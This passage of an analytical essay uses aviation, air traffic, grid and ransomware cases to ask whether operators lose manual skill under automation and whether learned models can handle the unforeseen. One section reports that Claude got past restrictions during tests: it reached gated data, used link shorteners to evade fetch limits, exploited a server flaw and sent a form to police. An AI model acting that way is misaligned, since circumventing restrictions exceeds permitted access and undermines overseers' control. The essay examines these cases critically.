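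The pilots heard two loud bangs, followed by many alerts about systems all over the aircraft. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said he stopped trying to keep track of everything that had failed and asked what still worked. The crew completed the required actions for the failures and returned to Singapore. The ATSB also examined the software the crew used to calculate the landing distance, the alerts during the final approach, and an engine the crew could not shut down. The Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, records no deaths among the 469 people on board, and the airline had the aircraft repaired.

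No crew could have rehearsed the combination of failures on Qantas 32. A group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers reviewed cockpit automation for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) lists the flight among the rare cases in which pilots had no checklist, or too many, and relied on their own knowledge, skill and experience. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* (2010) reports that the investigators highlighted how thoroughly and systematically the crew worked.

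The Qantas crew faced much easier circumstances than the Air France crew, so the different outcomes may not reflect better judgement. It was daytime, the captain was in his seat, and the damaged aircraft stayed controllable long enough for the pilots to work through the alerts. CAPA's *ATSB*, a summary of the investigators' early findings, also reports five flight crew on board, who could share the work, whereas two co-pilots were alone in the Air France cockpit when the autopilot disconnected. Much of the Qantas aircraft's automation also still worked.

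Qantas 32 is strong evidence that skilled people can handle an emergency that nobody wrote a procedure for. But Rolls-Royce, which made the engine, responded by adding automation rather than relying more on pilots. Besides removing the faulty parts, it added software that shuts the engine down before the disc can spin too fast.

### The British flight-planning failure of 2023

Before an aircraft enters British airspace, controllers need its flight plan, which software at the air traffic service NATS normally processes automatically. Aviation News Online reports that on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. Two waypoints on the route were far apart but had the same code, and the software could not identify which part of the route crossed British airspace. The main system stopped, and the backup stopped too when it tried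 to process the same plan.

Stopping was the safe response because a wrong flight plan could have misled a controller. NATS had to continue the service manually, according to *CAA to launch independent review of NATS technical issue* (2023), an article by the aerospace trade body ADS. Controllers could still see aircraft on radar and talk to pilots. But staff entering plans by hand could process only a small fraction of normal traffic, so NATS restricted the number of flights.

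The engineers did not know at first that a single flight plan had caused the failure. A panel set up by the regulator investigated their response and published its conclusions in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). Newswav (2024), quoting the panel, reports that a junior engineer on site began checks immediately. A more senior engineer received a call 34 minutes later, but colleagues could not readily verify that engineer's login details because of the system's design. The senior engineer then ran out of ways to fix the system remotely.

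The failure affected about 700,000 passengers. According to Aviation News Online, airlines cancelled the flights of 300,000 passengers, another 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and 300,000 had shorter delays. The controllers still knew how to separate aircraft, but they lacked information that only the software could supply quickly enough, so more practice would not have helped much.

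The backup protected NATS against a broken computer but not against a flight plan that the software could not handle. The 50 control centres in the earlier example have the same weakness because they all run identical software. A backup with different software might have processed the plan, or at least set it aside and processed the others.

### Ukraine's power grid

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. The companies used remote control software to open and close circuit breakers at their substations, and the attackers used remote access to open the breakers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the American electricity industry's security centre E-ISAC and the cybersecurity institute SANS, reports that they disconnected 30 substations at one company, Kyivoblenergo. About 225,000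 customers of the three companies lost power.

The problem was clear to the operators because customers were reporting that they had no electricity. But the attackers had also damaged some of the digital controls and erased parts of the software the operators needed to restart the system remotely. *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (Behr and Sobczak, 2016) reports that the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. Crews used them to restore power within six hours, and Kyivoblenergo's substations were back after about three hours.

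Although the published accounts describe the equipment in more detail than the crews' training, the crews must have known how to switch a substation by hand. They needed that knowledge to operate the old controls in the right order, but it would have been of little use at a substation that accepted only digital commands.

Switching by hand was also harder to sustain for a month than for an evening, because a distributor that normally runs dozens of substations from one room needs far more people if it has to send somebody to each one. The companies still had to operate under constraints after restoring power because they could no longer rely on their control systems.

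### Norsk Hydro

In the early hours of 19 March 2019, criminals encrypted computers across the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro and demanded a ransom. The attack affected 160 sites, according to IMD's business-school case study *Northmen vs. pirates*. The company refused to pay and rebuilt its systems. *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by 'Extensive Cyber-Attack'* (Meyer, 2019) reported on the day of the attack that the company was switching to manual operations "as far as possible".

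Hydro could not stop its potlines, the rows of cells that produce molten aluminium, because they have to run day and night. Security Affairs reports that staff ran them in manual mode, while some plants that shape metal into finished products stopped temporarily. Hydro reports that four of its five business areas produced close to normal amounts, but only with labour-intensive manual procedures and workarounds.

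The fifth, Extruded Solutions, which makes aluminium profiles, fared much worse. After a week, the business was running at 70 to 80 per cent, except for its Building Systems unit, which was still almost at a standstill, according to Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M*. Hydro put the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, or about $35 million to $41 million. BTW Media reports that the company's final estimate for 2019 was 650 to 750 million kroner, mostly from lost sales and repairs.

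Some of the lost sales came from trouble handling orders, which may explain why smelting recovered more easily than extrusion. An operator can keep a furnace at the right temperature without the company's network, but someone running a press also needs to know which profile to make, for whom and how many. Like the British controllers, the press operators may have had the manual skill they needed but lacked the information to use it.

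### Too few people to do the work by hand

An organisation's skill reserve is the unaided ability it still has when its automation fails. The British and Norwegian cases show that individual skill is only part of it. In an invented example, software processes 400 flight plans an hour, and six trained clerks on duty can each enter ten. When the software stops, the clerks can process 60 plans an hour, or 15 per cent of the normal number. If extra training made each of them twice as fast, they would still manage only 30 per cent. Without that training, processing all 400 plans an hour would take 40 clerks, and 34 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.

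No organisation is likely to pay for that, and it would often be wrong to. NATS could keep people safe by reducing traffic, so its lack of manual capacity caused delays and financial losses but no deaths. Hydro could stop its presses but not its potlines, and the pilots could not stop at all. Organisations therefore most need a reserve of manual skills for tasks that have to continue, and they can let other tasks stop if they can tolerate the delay.

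A company can also lose the ability to operate manually while its operators remain as skilled as before. If Ukraine's distributors had replaced their old substation controls with purely digital ones, their crews would have been unable to restore the power by hand. The example gives some support to Hollnagel's argument about gradual loss, because a manager could approve such replacements one substation at a time without noticing that the company was giving up its backup. It does not show that the loss is permanent, since a company can pay to reinstall manual controls.

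In the three cases on the ground, people mostly returned to methods they or their colleagues already knew. Only the Qantas crew clearly had to work out what to do in a situation nobody had foreseen. One case cannot show how often operators succeed at that, or whether a machine could have done it.

### What carries over to learned models

None of the systems that failed in these five emergencies was a learned model. Engineers had written the rules for the flight computers, the flight-planning software and the grid controls, and in Ukraine and Norway the software failed because somebody attacked it.

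The lessons about capacity should apply almost unchanged to learned models, which criminals can encrypt as easily as any other software. Whatever kind of machine has stopped, the people who take over need enough trained colleagues, equipment they can work by hand, and the information the machine used to provide.

The lessons about noticing a failure carry over less well to learned models. All five emergencies had obvious signs: a disconnected autopilot, loud bangs, a stopped system, a power cut and encrypted computers. A learned model that receives an unusual flight plan may neither stop nor raise an error. It may process the plan correctly, which would have prevented the disruption to 700,000 people, or it may produce a plausible but wrong result that nobody questions. The closest parallel among these cases is the Air France flight director, which kept showing the pilot where to steer when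 he should have ignored it.

Learned models may also be harder to repair. NATS could eventually trace its failure to one flight plan and correct how its software handled such plans. Engineers can retrain a learned model after a failure, but they may not be able to find a particular rule that caused it or be sure that the new version will handle every similar case.

### The recoveries that nobody investigates

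Five famous emergencies cannot show how often operators succeed. Investigators study accidents in detail, while a crew that deals with a fault and lands on time may leave only a line in a maintenance log. Accident reports alone would therefore make pilots seem much worse at their job than they are.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group tried to correct for this. Besides data on accidents and incidents, it used data from observers who sat in the cockpit on normal flights. In these observations, crews had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of flights and with bad weather on almost 60 per cent. Only one flight in ten went entirely as the crew had originally programmed it. The group concluded that pilots regularly reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

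A rough calculation shows that malfunctions rarely end in accidents. If 20 per cent of flights have a malfunction, that is 200,000 flights in every million. Airlines had 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, according to IATA. Even if a malfunction had contributed to every accident, only about one in 150,000 flights with a malfunction would have ended in one. The malfunction and accident rates come from different years and airlines, and many of the malfunctions were probably trivial. The calculation also cannot separate what the pilots contributed from what the aircraft's backup systems did.

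The accident reports that the group reviewed give a less flattering picture. A single accident can appear in several rows of this table.

| Factor identified in the accident report | Share of accidents reviewed |
|---|---|
| Error in flying or controlling the aircraft by hand | Over 60% |
| Pilots out of the control loop | Over 50% |
| Reduced awareness of the situation | Over 50% |
| Wrong automation mode selected | 27% |
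| Too much confidence in the automation | About 25% |
| Aircraft malfunction | 15% |

The 60 per cent figure covers wrong flap and power settings and missed taxiway turns as well as clumsy steering, so it does not show that poor hand flying caused that share of accidents, let alone that lost skill did. Pilots may also make many of the same errors on flights that end safely. The group was studying how crews control an aircraft's path, so the accidents it reviewed may include more of these errors than accidents in general. Nearly every group of airline staff and trainers it interviewed raised a possible decline in manual skill, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines usually do not measure it.

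Leonidov's more recent accident figures point the same way, but they too cover only flights that went wrong.

The effect of selection is clearest for malfunctions. They were a factor in over 50 per cent of the major incidents that the working group reviewed, in which the pilots coped, but in only 15 per cent of the accidents. This fits the view that pilots handle broken equipment well, but the comparison probably overstates their skill, since a serious malfunction is often the reason a successful flight is recorded as a major incident.

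The observers also saw pilots struggle on flights that ended well, almost none of which would appear in an accident database. Some crews approached the runway too fast, too high or otherwise outside the limits for a stable approach. Of these approaches, 87 per cent ended in a normal landing and 10 per cent in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, for example by touching down slightly too far along the runway. In the remaining 3 per cent, the crew abandoned the landing and climbed away, as pilots train to do. In 98 per cent of those climbs, the crew exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

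BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which similar Airbus aircraft lost their airspeed readings, as Air France 447 did. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and the stall warning sounded in nine. Unlike the crew of flight 447, every crew kept the aircraft under control, usually by holding a normal cruising attitude or descending. BEA's simulation suggests that if the pilot of flight 447 had not touched the controls, the aircraft's height and pitch would have changed little at first, though it would gradually have rolled to the left.

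The crew of flight 447 did not use the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but BEA found no sign that any of the 13 earlier crews had used it either, and four had not correctly identified the problem. Because those flights ended safely, Airbus, Air France and the regulators assumed that the procedure was keeping the risk under control. They concentrated on replacing the probes, although European regulators had decided not to make this compulsory. Air France fitted the new model to its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off.

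## Whether opaque algorithms can handle the unanticipated themselves

If machines could handle situations nobody foresaw, it would matter much less that operators were losing the ability to do so. Hollnagel ruled this out on the premise that people, unlike machines, can imagine what may come of their actions. He added that digitalisation is "not even remotely intelligent" and that its algorithms are good at solving well-defined problems. That was a fair description of the software in most control rooms when he wrote, but AI has changed a great deal since.

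### Where written rules run out

Conventional automation follows rules of the form "if this happens, do that". For example, an emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant closes certain valves if the pressure passes a limit. The conditions in such rules reflect what the engineers thought could happen.

When something unanticipated happens, the software may have no rule that applies and do nothing, or it may detect that it cannot continue and stop, as the British flight-planning system did in 2023. The worst case is a rule that applies when it shouldn't. One such rule silenced the stall warning on Air France 447 at very low measured speeds, presumably because airliners do not normally fly that slowly. The software could not check whether the rule still made sense. But engineers can at least read such a rule after an accident and correct it.

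### Learned systems outside their training data

During training, software adjusts a learned model's weights until its outputs match a large number of examples, so the model doesn't need a list of conditions. The model then responds to a new input much as it does to similar examples. A model trained on enough pictures of roadworks can recognise traffic cones in an arrangement that no engineer described. Learned models therefore often handle slightly unfamiliar situations better than written rules do.

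They have more trouble with inputs that differ a lot from the training data, because they usually produce an answer anyway. Suppose a model sorts what a camera sees into "open lane", "closed lane" and "vehicle". It gives each category a raw score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. For scores of 4, 1 and 0, the share for "open lane" is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 0.94

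The model's figure of 94 per cent for an open lane only measures how likely that category is compared with the other two. The model has no "none of these" category, so if the camera image is unlike any training example, such as a lane covered in foam, the figure may still be 94 per cent. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but it has to detect kinds of input that they did not foresee either.

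A situation can also look familiar but require an unusual response. California's highway police sometimes run a "traffic break", in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. A system trained mostly on ordinary traffic may treat the patrol cars as slow cars that it should overtake.

### Dark traffic lights and closed lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but some unusual situations have caused them trouble. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

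Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car sent Waymo's staff a request to confirm that it could go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. To use invented numbers, if staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 60 arrive, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 20 minutes.

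Waymo's engineers had foreseen that a traffic light might go dark, but apparently not what would happen when thousands did at once. Although each car failed safely, together they made the city's traffic worse. Waymo also had too few people to help the cars, much as Britain had too few staff to enter flight plans by hand. The company responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need less help.

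The problems on freeways were more worrying because the cars kept going. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and issued a recall over how its cars detected construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company told federal regulators in June that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. Waymo later resumed the rides, and on 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

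California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department found an "imminent hazard" to public safety because the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working. Waymo replied that the construction zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped its driverless freeway rides in other states while it reviewed them.

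Every designer of a driverless car expects roadworks, although the layout of cones, signs and vehicles varies. If a learned system can fail repeatedly at something its designers expected, it is hard to be confident that it will handle things they did not expect. The earlier corrections had also failed to solve the problem, which supports the concern that engineers cannot be sure a retrained model will handle every similar case. These are only a few incidents over a great many miles, and human drivers enter closed lanes too. But three cars entering the same closure is the kind of correlated failure that an average crash rate can hide.

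### Reasoning through new problems

The general models behind today's chatbots and AI agents are more flexible than software built for one task. Developers first train them to predict text from an enormous range of sources, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. On a hard problem, such a model writes out intermediate steps, tries an approach, checks it and starts again if it fails.

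This helps with unanticipated situations because they are often new combinations of familiar events. In the earlier example, a radio fails just as the screen starts showing the wrong labels. Given a description of this, a general model could work out that the procedure for a lost radio depends on the labels, predict what would happen if the controller followed it, and suggest another way to identify the aircraft. The model has also been trained on accounts of more emergencies than any controller will read, so it could draw on similar cases it knows only from description, which Fitts and colleagues thought in 1951 that only a person could do.

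Hollnagel's premise is therefore no longer true as a general statement. Machines can now work out the likely results of actions in situations their designers never considered. They do not need to be aware of doing so to exercise control, just as Watt's governor regulated the speed of a steam engine without awareness.

Some of the best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mainly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and nobody can do that much work by following a list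 of responses prepared in advance.

AI has also proved mathematical statements that people had failed to prove for generations, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The training data could not have contained that proof, because none existed. This is clear evidence that a model can do more than repeat what people already know.

The length of METR's time horizons is less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute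 to 5-hour tasks. Both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on METR's chart do not represent equal gains in ability.

These successes are mostly on tasks whose answers someone can check, which is a bigger problem for anyone running a hazardous process. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier, and warned that it might not extend to other work. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

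Models may also perform worse at work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The companies were measuring their own research work, which is messier than a test but still not much like air traffic control.

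Hollnagel's remark about well-defined problems has therefore held up better than his premise about imagination. The Riemann hypothesis was extremely hard but well defined, whereas an operator in an emergency may first have to work out what the problem is.

### When one wrong answer is enough

A model's ceiling is the hardest thing it can do, at least occasionally. Its floor is what it can be relied on to do every time. Mathematics rewards a high ceiling. Suppose a model has only a 2 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and that a computer can check every proof. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

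1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

The 199 or so failures used only computing time. A controller who has to turn one of two converging aircraft gets a single attempt, and nobody can check the answer before the aircraft move, so a 2 per cent chance of success stays at 2 per cent.

Emergencies often require several correct steps in a row. If a machine gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right only about 74 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74).

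Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tried to measure models' basic competence with 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. But when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a group, the average for those five fell to 86 per cent. Given several tries, the five could always produce correct answers in the same groups, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

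Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all the models' wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. If a model replaces an operator whose work depends on sight, it may misread the scene and confidently choose the wrong action, even if it reasons well.

The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in early trials. They also chose tasks that most people can do, though people may still get some wrong. People's worst performance can also be poor, as the pilots' navigation errors in NASA's simulator showed. One difference is that thousands of copies of the same model may all misread the same picture.

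An AI model's high peak performance can still be valuable in an emergency if there is time to try things and mistakes can be undone. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list these conditions among the features that should determine how much people hand over to AI. They suggest automatic checking for work that is easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, and stricter limits on irreversible actions. AI might have been very useful in the British flight-planning failure, because finding the one troublesome flight plan resembles the software tasks that models do well, and engineers could have tested any proposed answer before restarting the system. Letting the same model steer Air France 447 in the minutes after its airspeed readings failed would have been much riskier.

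### Models that work around restrictions

Someone who improvises in an emergency also needs to know when to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which its model Claude took actions it should not have on real computer systems. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In others, it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted sensitive forms.

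One of those forms went to a police department investigating a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model's message, which offered information about the case and described "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal in the cases it had found. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

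These cases count against Hollnagel's view that machines cannot go beyond what their designers had in mind. Nobody told Claude to use a link shortener. In Ashby's terms, the model had more responses than its designers had foreseen, which is what handling an unanticipated situation requires. But people had tried to rule out some of those responses.

In a hazardous process, a restriction often has a reason that isn't visible at the time. For example, a valve may be locked because a maintenance worker is inside the pipework. An experienced operator who didn't know why it was locked would normally stop and ask. A model that treated the lock as an obstacle could kill the worker, even if it handled the rest of the emergency well. Claude's actions on websites show that better problem-solving doesn't automatically bring the restraint that operators need, though they don't show how often a model would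 bypass a lock in a plant.

Models can also fail to notice that their situation differs from the one they were told to expect. After earlier and more serious incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. *When AI crosses the line* compares three incidents. In the last, the newest of the Anthropic models involved concluded without prompting that its target was real, and stopped. Anthropic cautiously took this as evidence that more capable models respond more appropriately, but three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The article also objects that the control that worked was the model's judgement, which a firm "cannot specify or audit".

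### Accuracy without explanation

The objection that algorithms are opaque also applies to operators' judgement. Nobody can read a pilot's brain, so airlines rely on tests and experience. This raises the question of whether an algorithm that performs well in tests needs to be understandable.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors often don't need to understand how a system reaches its decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation is a poor guide to whether a treatment helps. London concluded that doctors should rely on careful tests of results, and that patients may die if people choose a less accurate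 system because they can understand it.

Medical history gives this argument considerable support. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack patients to suppress irregular heartbeats, which they sensibly believed led to sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but a large trial around 1990 found that patients who took them were more likely to die than those who did not.

London wanted developers to validate a system for a particular task and people to use it only for that task, however accurate it is. An objection is that nobody can tell where a system's validated performance ends without understanding how it reaches its answers.

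Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) worked on models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A readable model had learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Their death rate was lower because hospitals had considered them so vulnerable that they gave them intensive care. The model's predictions were accurate as long as that care continued, but would have become dangerously wrong if a hospital had used them to send asthma patients home. A neural network trained on the same records might have contained the same pattern without anyone being able to see it.

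Statistical testing alone cannot show that a system will handle unanticipated situations. If a system makes no errors in 30,000 independent tests, its true error rate is probably below about 3/30,000, or one in 10,000, which is the usual 95 per cent limit. But this calculation assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. It gives no limit for situations the tests did not include, and tests that people design cannot, by definition, include situations nobody anticipated. The assumption is safer for the drugs London discusses, because human bodies change little from year to year, while traffic, software and procedures change all the time.

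The reply does not show that readable software is safe, though. Engineers could read every rule in the British flight-planning system and still did not foresee two distant waypoints with the same code. Understanding a system helps people look for its limits but doesn't guarantee they will find them. Explanations of learned models can also mislead. Tomašev and colleagues warn that methods for explaining AI may not be reliable or scalable enough to establish trust, and that current models tend to be overconfident even when wrong.

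London's argument therefore works best for frequent, stable tasks whose results people can measure, such as reading mammograms. It is weakest for unanticipated situations, which have no results to measure yet. Opacity makes it harder to know beforehand whether a machine will handle a new situation, though it does not prevent the machine from doing so.

### Explanations and operating limits in aviation

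European aviation regulators want explanations and limits. EASA published guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Neither sets out how to approve a system that acts without human oversight.

Under the guidance, developers should define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a tool that analyses runway images, these might include the range of light, visibility and camera angles. The developer has to show that the training and test data represent those conditions. During use, the system should monitor its inputs, alert the operator when they fall outside the domain, and give a confidence level for its output.

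EASA asks for explanations suited to the person who needs them, and does not require anyone to be able to read all of a model's weights. A controller needs a relevant explanation that they can understand in time to act on it. Engineers and accident investigators need more detail, including recorded data that lets them reconstruct what the system did. This is a sensible compromise between London and his critics, because it relies on testing to establish performance and on limits to keep the system within the conditions the tests cover.

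The limits are hardest to set for combinations of conditions. If ten conditions can each take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations, and testers will try only a small share of them. Every reading may be within its permitted range even though nobody has seen that combination before. EASA partly addresses this in its guidance by asking developers to consider how inputs are distributed as well as their ranges, but a monitor can still miss an unfamiliar combination.

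General models fit this approach badly. People value them because they can deal with almost any subject, so their operating conditions are hard to specify. EASA's 2024 guidance also covered only supervised and unsupervised learning, and left reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, for later.

Even if a monitor works perfectly, someone has to take over when it detects that the situation is outside the system's limits, and they have to do so in conditions the system was not designed for. EASA's approach to the unanticipated therefore still depends on an operator who has kept in practice and knows what is going on.

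## Whether the loss can be prevented or reversed

Hollnagel's claim that people lose control "irretrievably" would be wrong if organisations could keep their operators in practice at an acceptable cost, or could rebuild operators' skills after they were lost. Engineers and psychologists have proposed ways to keep operators in practice for more than 40 years, and regulators have made some of these methods compulsory. There is much less evidence about whether lost skills can be rebuilt.

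### Practice by hand and in simulators

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that suggestion was "laughable", she wrote, managers would have to provide a simulator instead. A primitive simulator can teach people the basic behaviour of a process, but they can learn fast and accurate reactions only on a realistic one. Simple pictures of a control panel can teach operators to recognise only those faults that are visible once the readings have settled. To learn to recognise a fault from the way the readings change, they need a simulator that shows the process changing over time.

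Operators cannot use a simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted trainers to teach general strategies instead of specific responses, for example by simulating a rare event that the trainers knew about and the trainees did not. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence in situations the instructions did not cover. It is unclear how well training in general strategies works. Practice did not help the NASA pilots with puzzling instruments, but it probably covered only a few familiar failures, so it was probably not a test of this kind of training.

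She also warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often on purpose, because they would stop trusting it.

Operators who often have to intervene in an automated system get plenty of practice in their normal work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Yet a system that has not failed for five years looks to managers like a good place to save money on training.

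### How much skill to hold in reserve

Gan and Gan turned this problem into a calculation. They consider an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automatic checker, and ask how well the staff could detect a particular kind of error if the checker stopped. Their model keeps account of skill in the way a warehouse keeps account of stock:

skill next period = skill that survives from this period + practice and training that newly take effect

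Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1 whenever the checker is down, and loses 10 per cent of its skill each period. It starts retraining people as soon as the checker fails, but the training has no effect until four periods later.

| Periods since the failure | Skill, starting from 1 | Skill, starting from 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
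| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

New training takes effect in period 4, so the organisation has to rely on its existing skill for four periods. Because skill declines three times in that interval, it has to start at 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.372. If it starts at exactly 1, it falls short after one period, and the retraining comes too late for the decisions people make before period 4.

Training already under way lowers the starting level needed. If trainees will add 0.2 one period after the failure, a starting level of about 1.15 is enough. Staff may also keep up their skill by checking work by hand during the failure.

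Gan and Gan chose the 10 per cent figure as an illustration and did not say how long a period is. If a period is a month, skill halves after about six and a half months (0.9^6.5 ≈ 0.50), as accuracy did in the large review of procedural skills. The two measures of skill differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide. At 10 per cent a month, if retraining took a year instead of four months, the organisation would need to start with 1/0.9¹¹ ≈ 3.2 times the required skill. Few organisations could manage that, so where training is slow, people have to practise continually.

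### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Organisations may choose to let skill decline even if they foresee the consequences. If an automated checker catches 60 of every 100 errors, a skilled person can look for the other 40, but if it catches 99, only one is left. Skill is therefore worth less while a better checker is working, and an organisation that weighs the cost of practice against its benefits will pay for less practice.

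Gan and Gan compared three imaginary organisations that differ only in how good their checkers are. Each pays for all the harm its missed errors cause, so none cuts training at others' expense. The percentages are the share of errors detected.

| Checker | While it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
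| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker gives its staff no routine practice and only a little training. When the checker fails after a long period of working well, the staff detect 21.5 per cent of errors, not much more than the 12.6 per cent that people with no training in the task would detect. But the organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once, and within ten periods the gap between it and the organisation with the weakest checker shrinks from 53.5 percentage points to about 6.

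These results come from a model whose settings the authors chose, not from measurements. In this example, skill declines by 15 per cent a period, not 10, and in the long run the checker is out of action a fifth of the time. The model assumes that everyone notices the failure immediately, that the failed checker provides no information, and that people and the checker contribute independent evidence. It leaves out automation bias. Some tools also make expertise more valuable, and a better tool of that kind need not lead to less practice.

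The quick recovery also depends on the assumption that training started in one period takes effect in the next. If it took four periods, as in the earlier calculation, people would hardly improve at first. In the model, an organisation can also buy training on the same terms however long it has neglected it. In reality, the people who could have taught it may have retired. The model therefore illustrates well how a reversible loss can do serious damage before anyone reverses it, but it cannot show whether a loss could be permanent.

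In the long run, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest, 8.8 per cent compared with 15.0 per cent. During failures, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 per cent and the one with the weakest misses 23.0 per cent. The case for handing tasks to machines involves the same trade-off, and an organisation that cares only about its average would accept it.

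An organisation can protect itself against a failure of the checker by setting a minimum level of skill for its staff. In the model, always keeping enough skill to detect at least half of the errors without the checker adds about 15 per cent to the costs of the organisation with the best checker, and nothing to the costs of the other two. Staff can also flag work more readily during a failure, which requires no extra skill. If they accept wrongly flagging 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, those with the best checker detect 50.6 per cent of errors when it first fails, instead of 21.5 per cent. However, they also hold up more sound work, much as an air traffic service delays flights when it restricts traffic.

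Organisations keep less skill if other people bear the cost of their mistakes. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that pays for only 30 per cent of the harm detects 23 per cent of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50 per cent if it pays for all the harm. Making companies liable for accidents would therefore help, but the organisation with the best checker let its skill decline even though it paid for all the harm.

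### Rules that require practice

Some regulators already require operators to keep up a minimum amount of practice. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* requires nuclear power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can resume work, including a full plant tour and all shift-handover procedures. All operators must also pass an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

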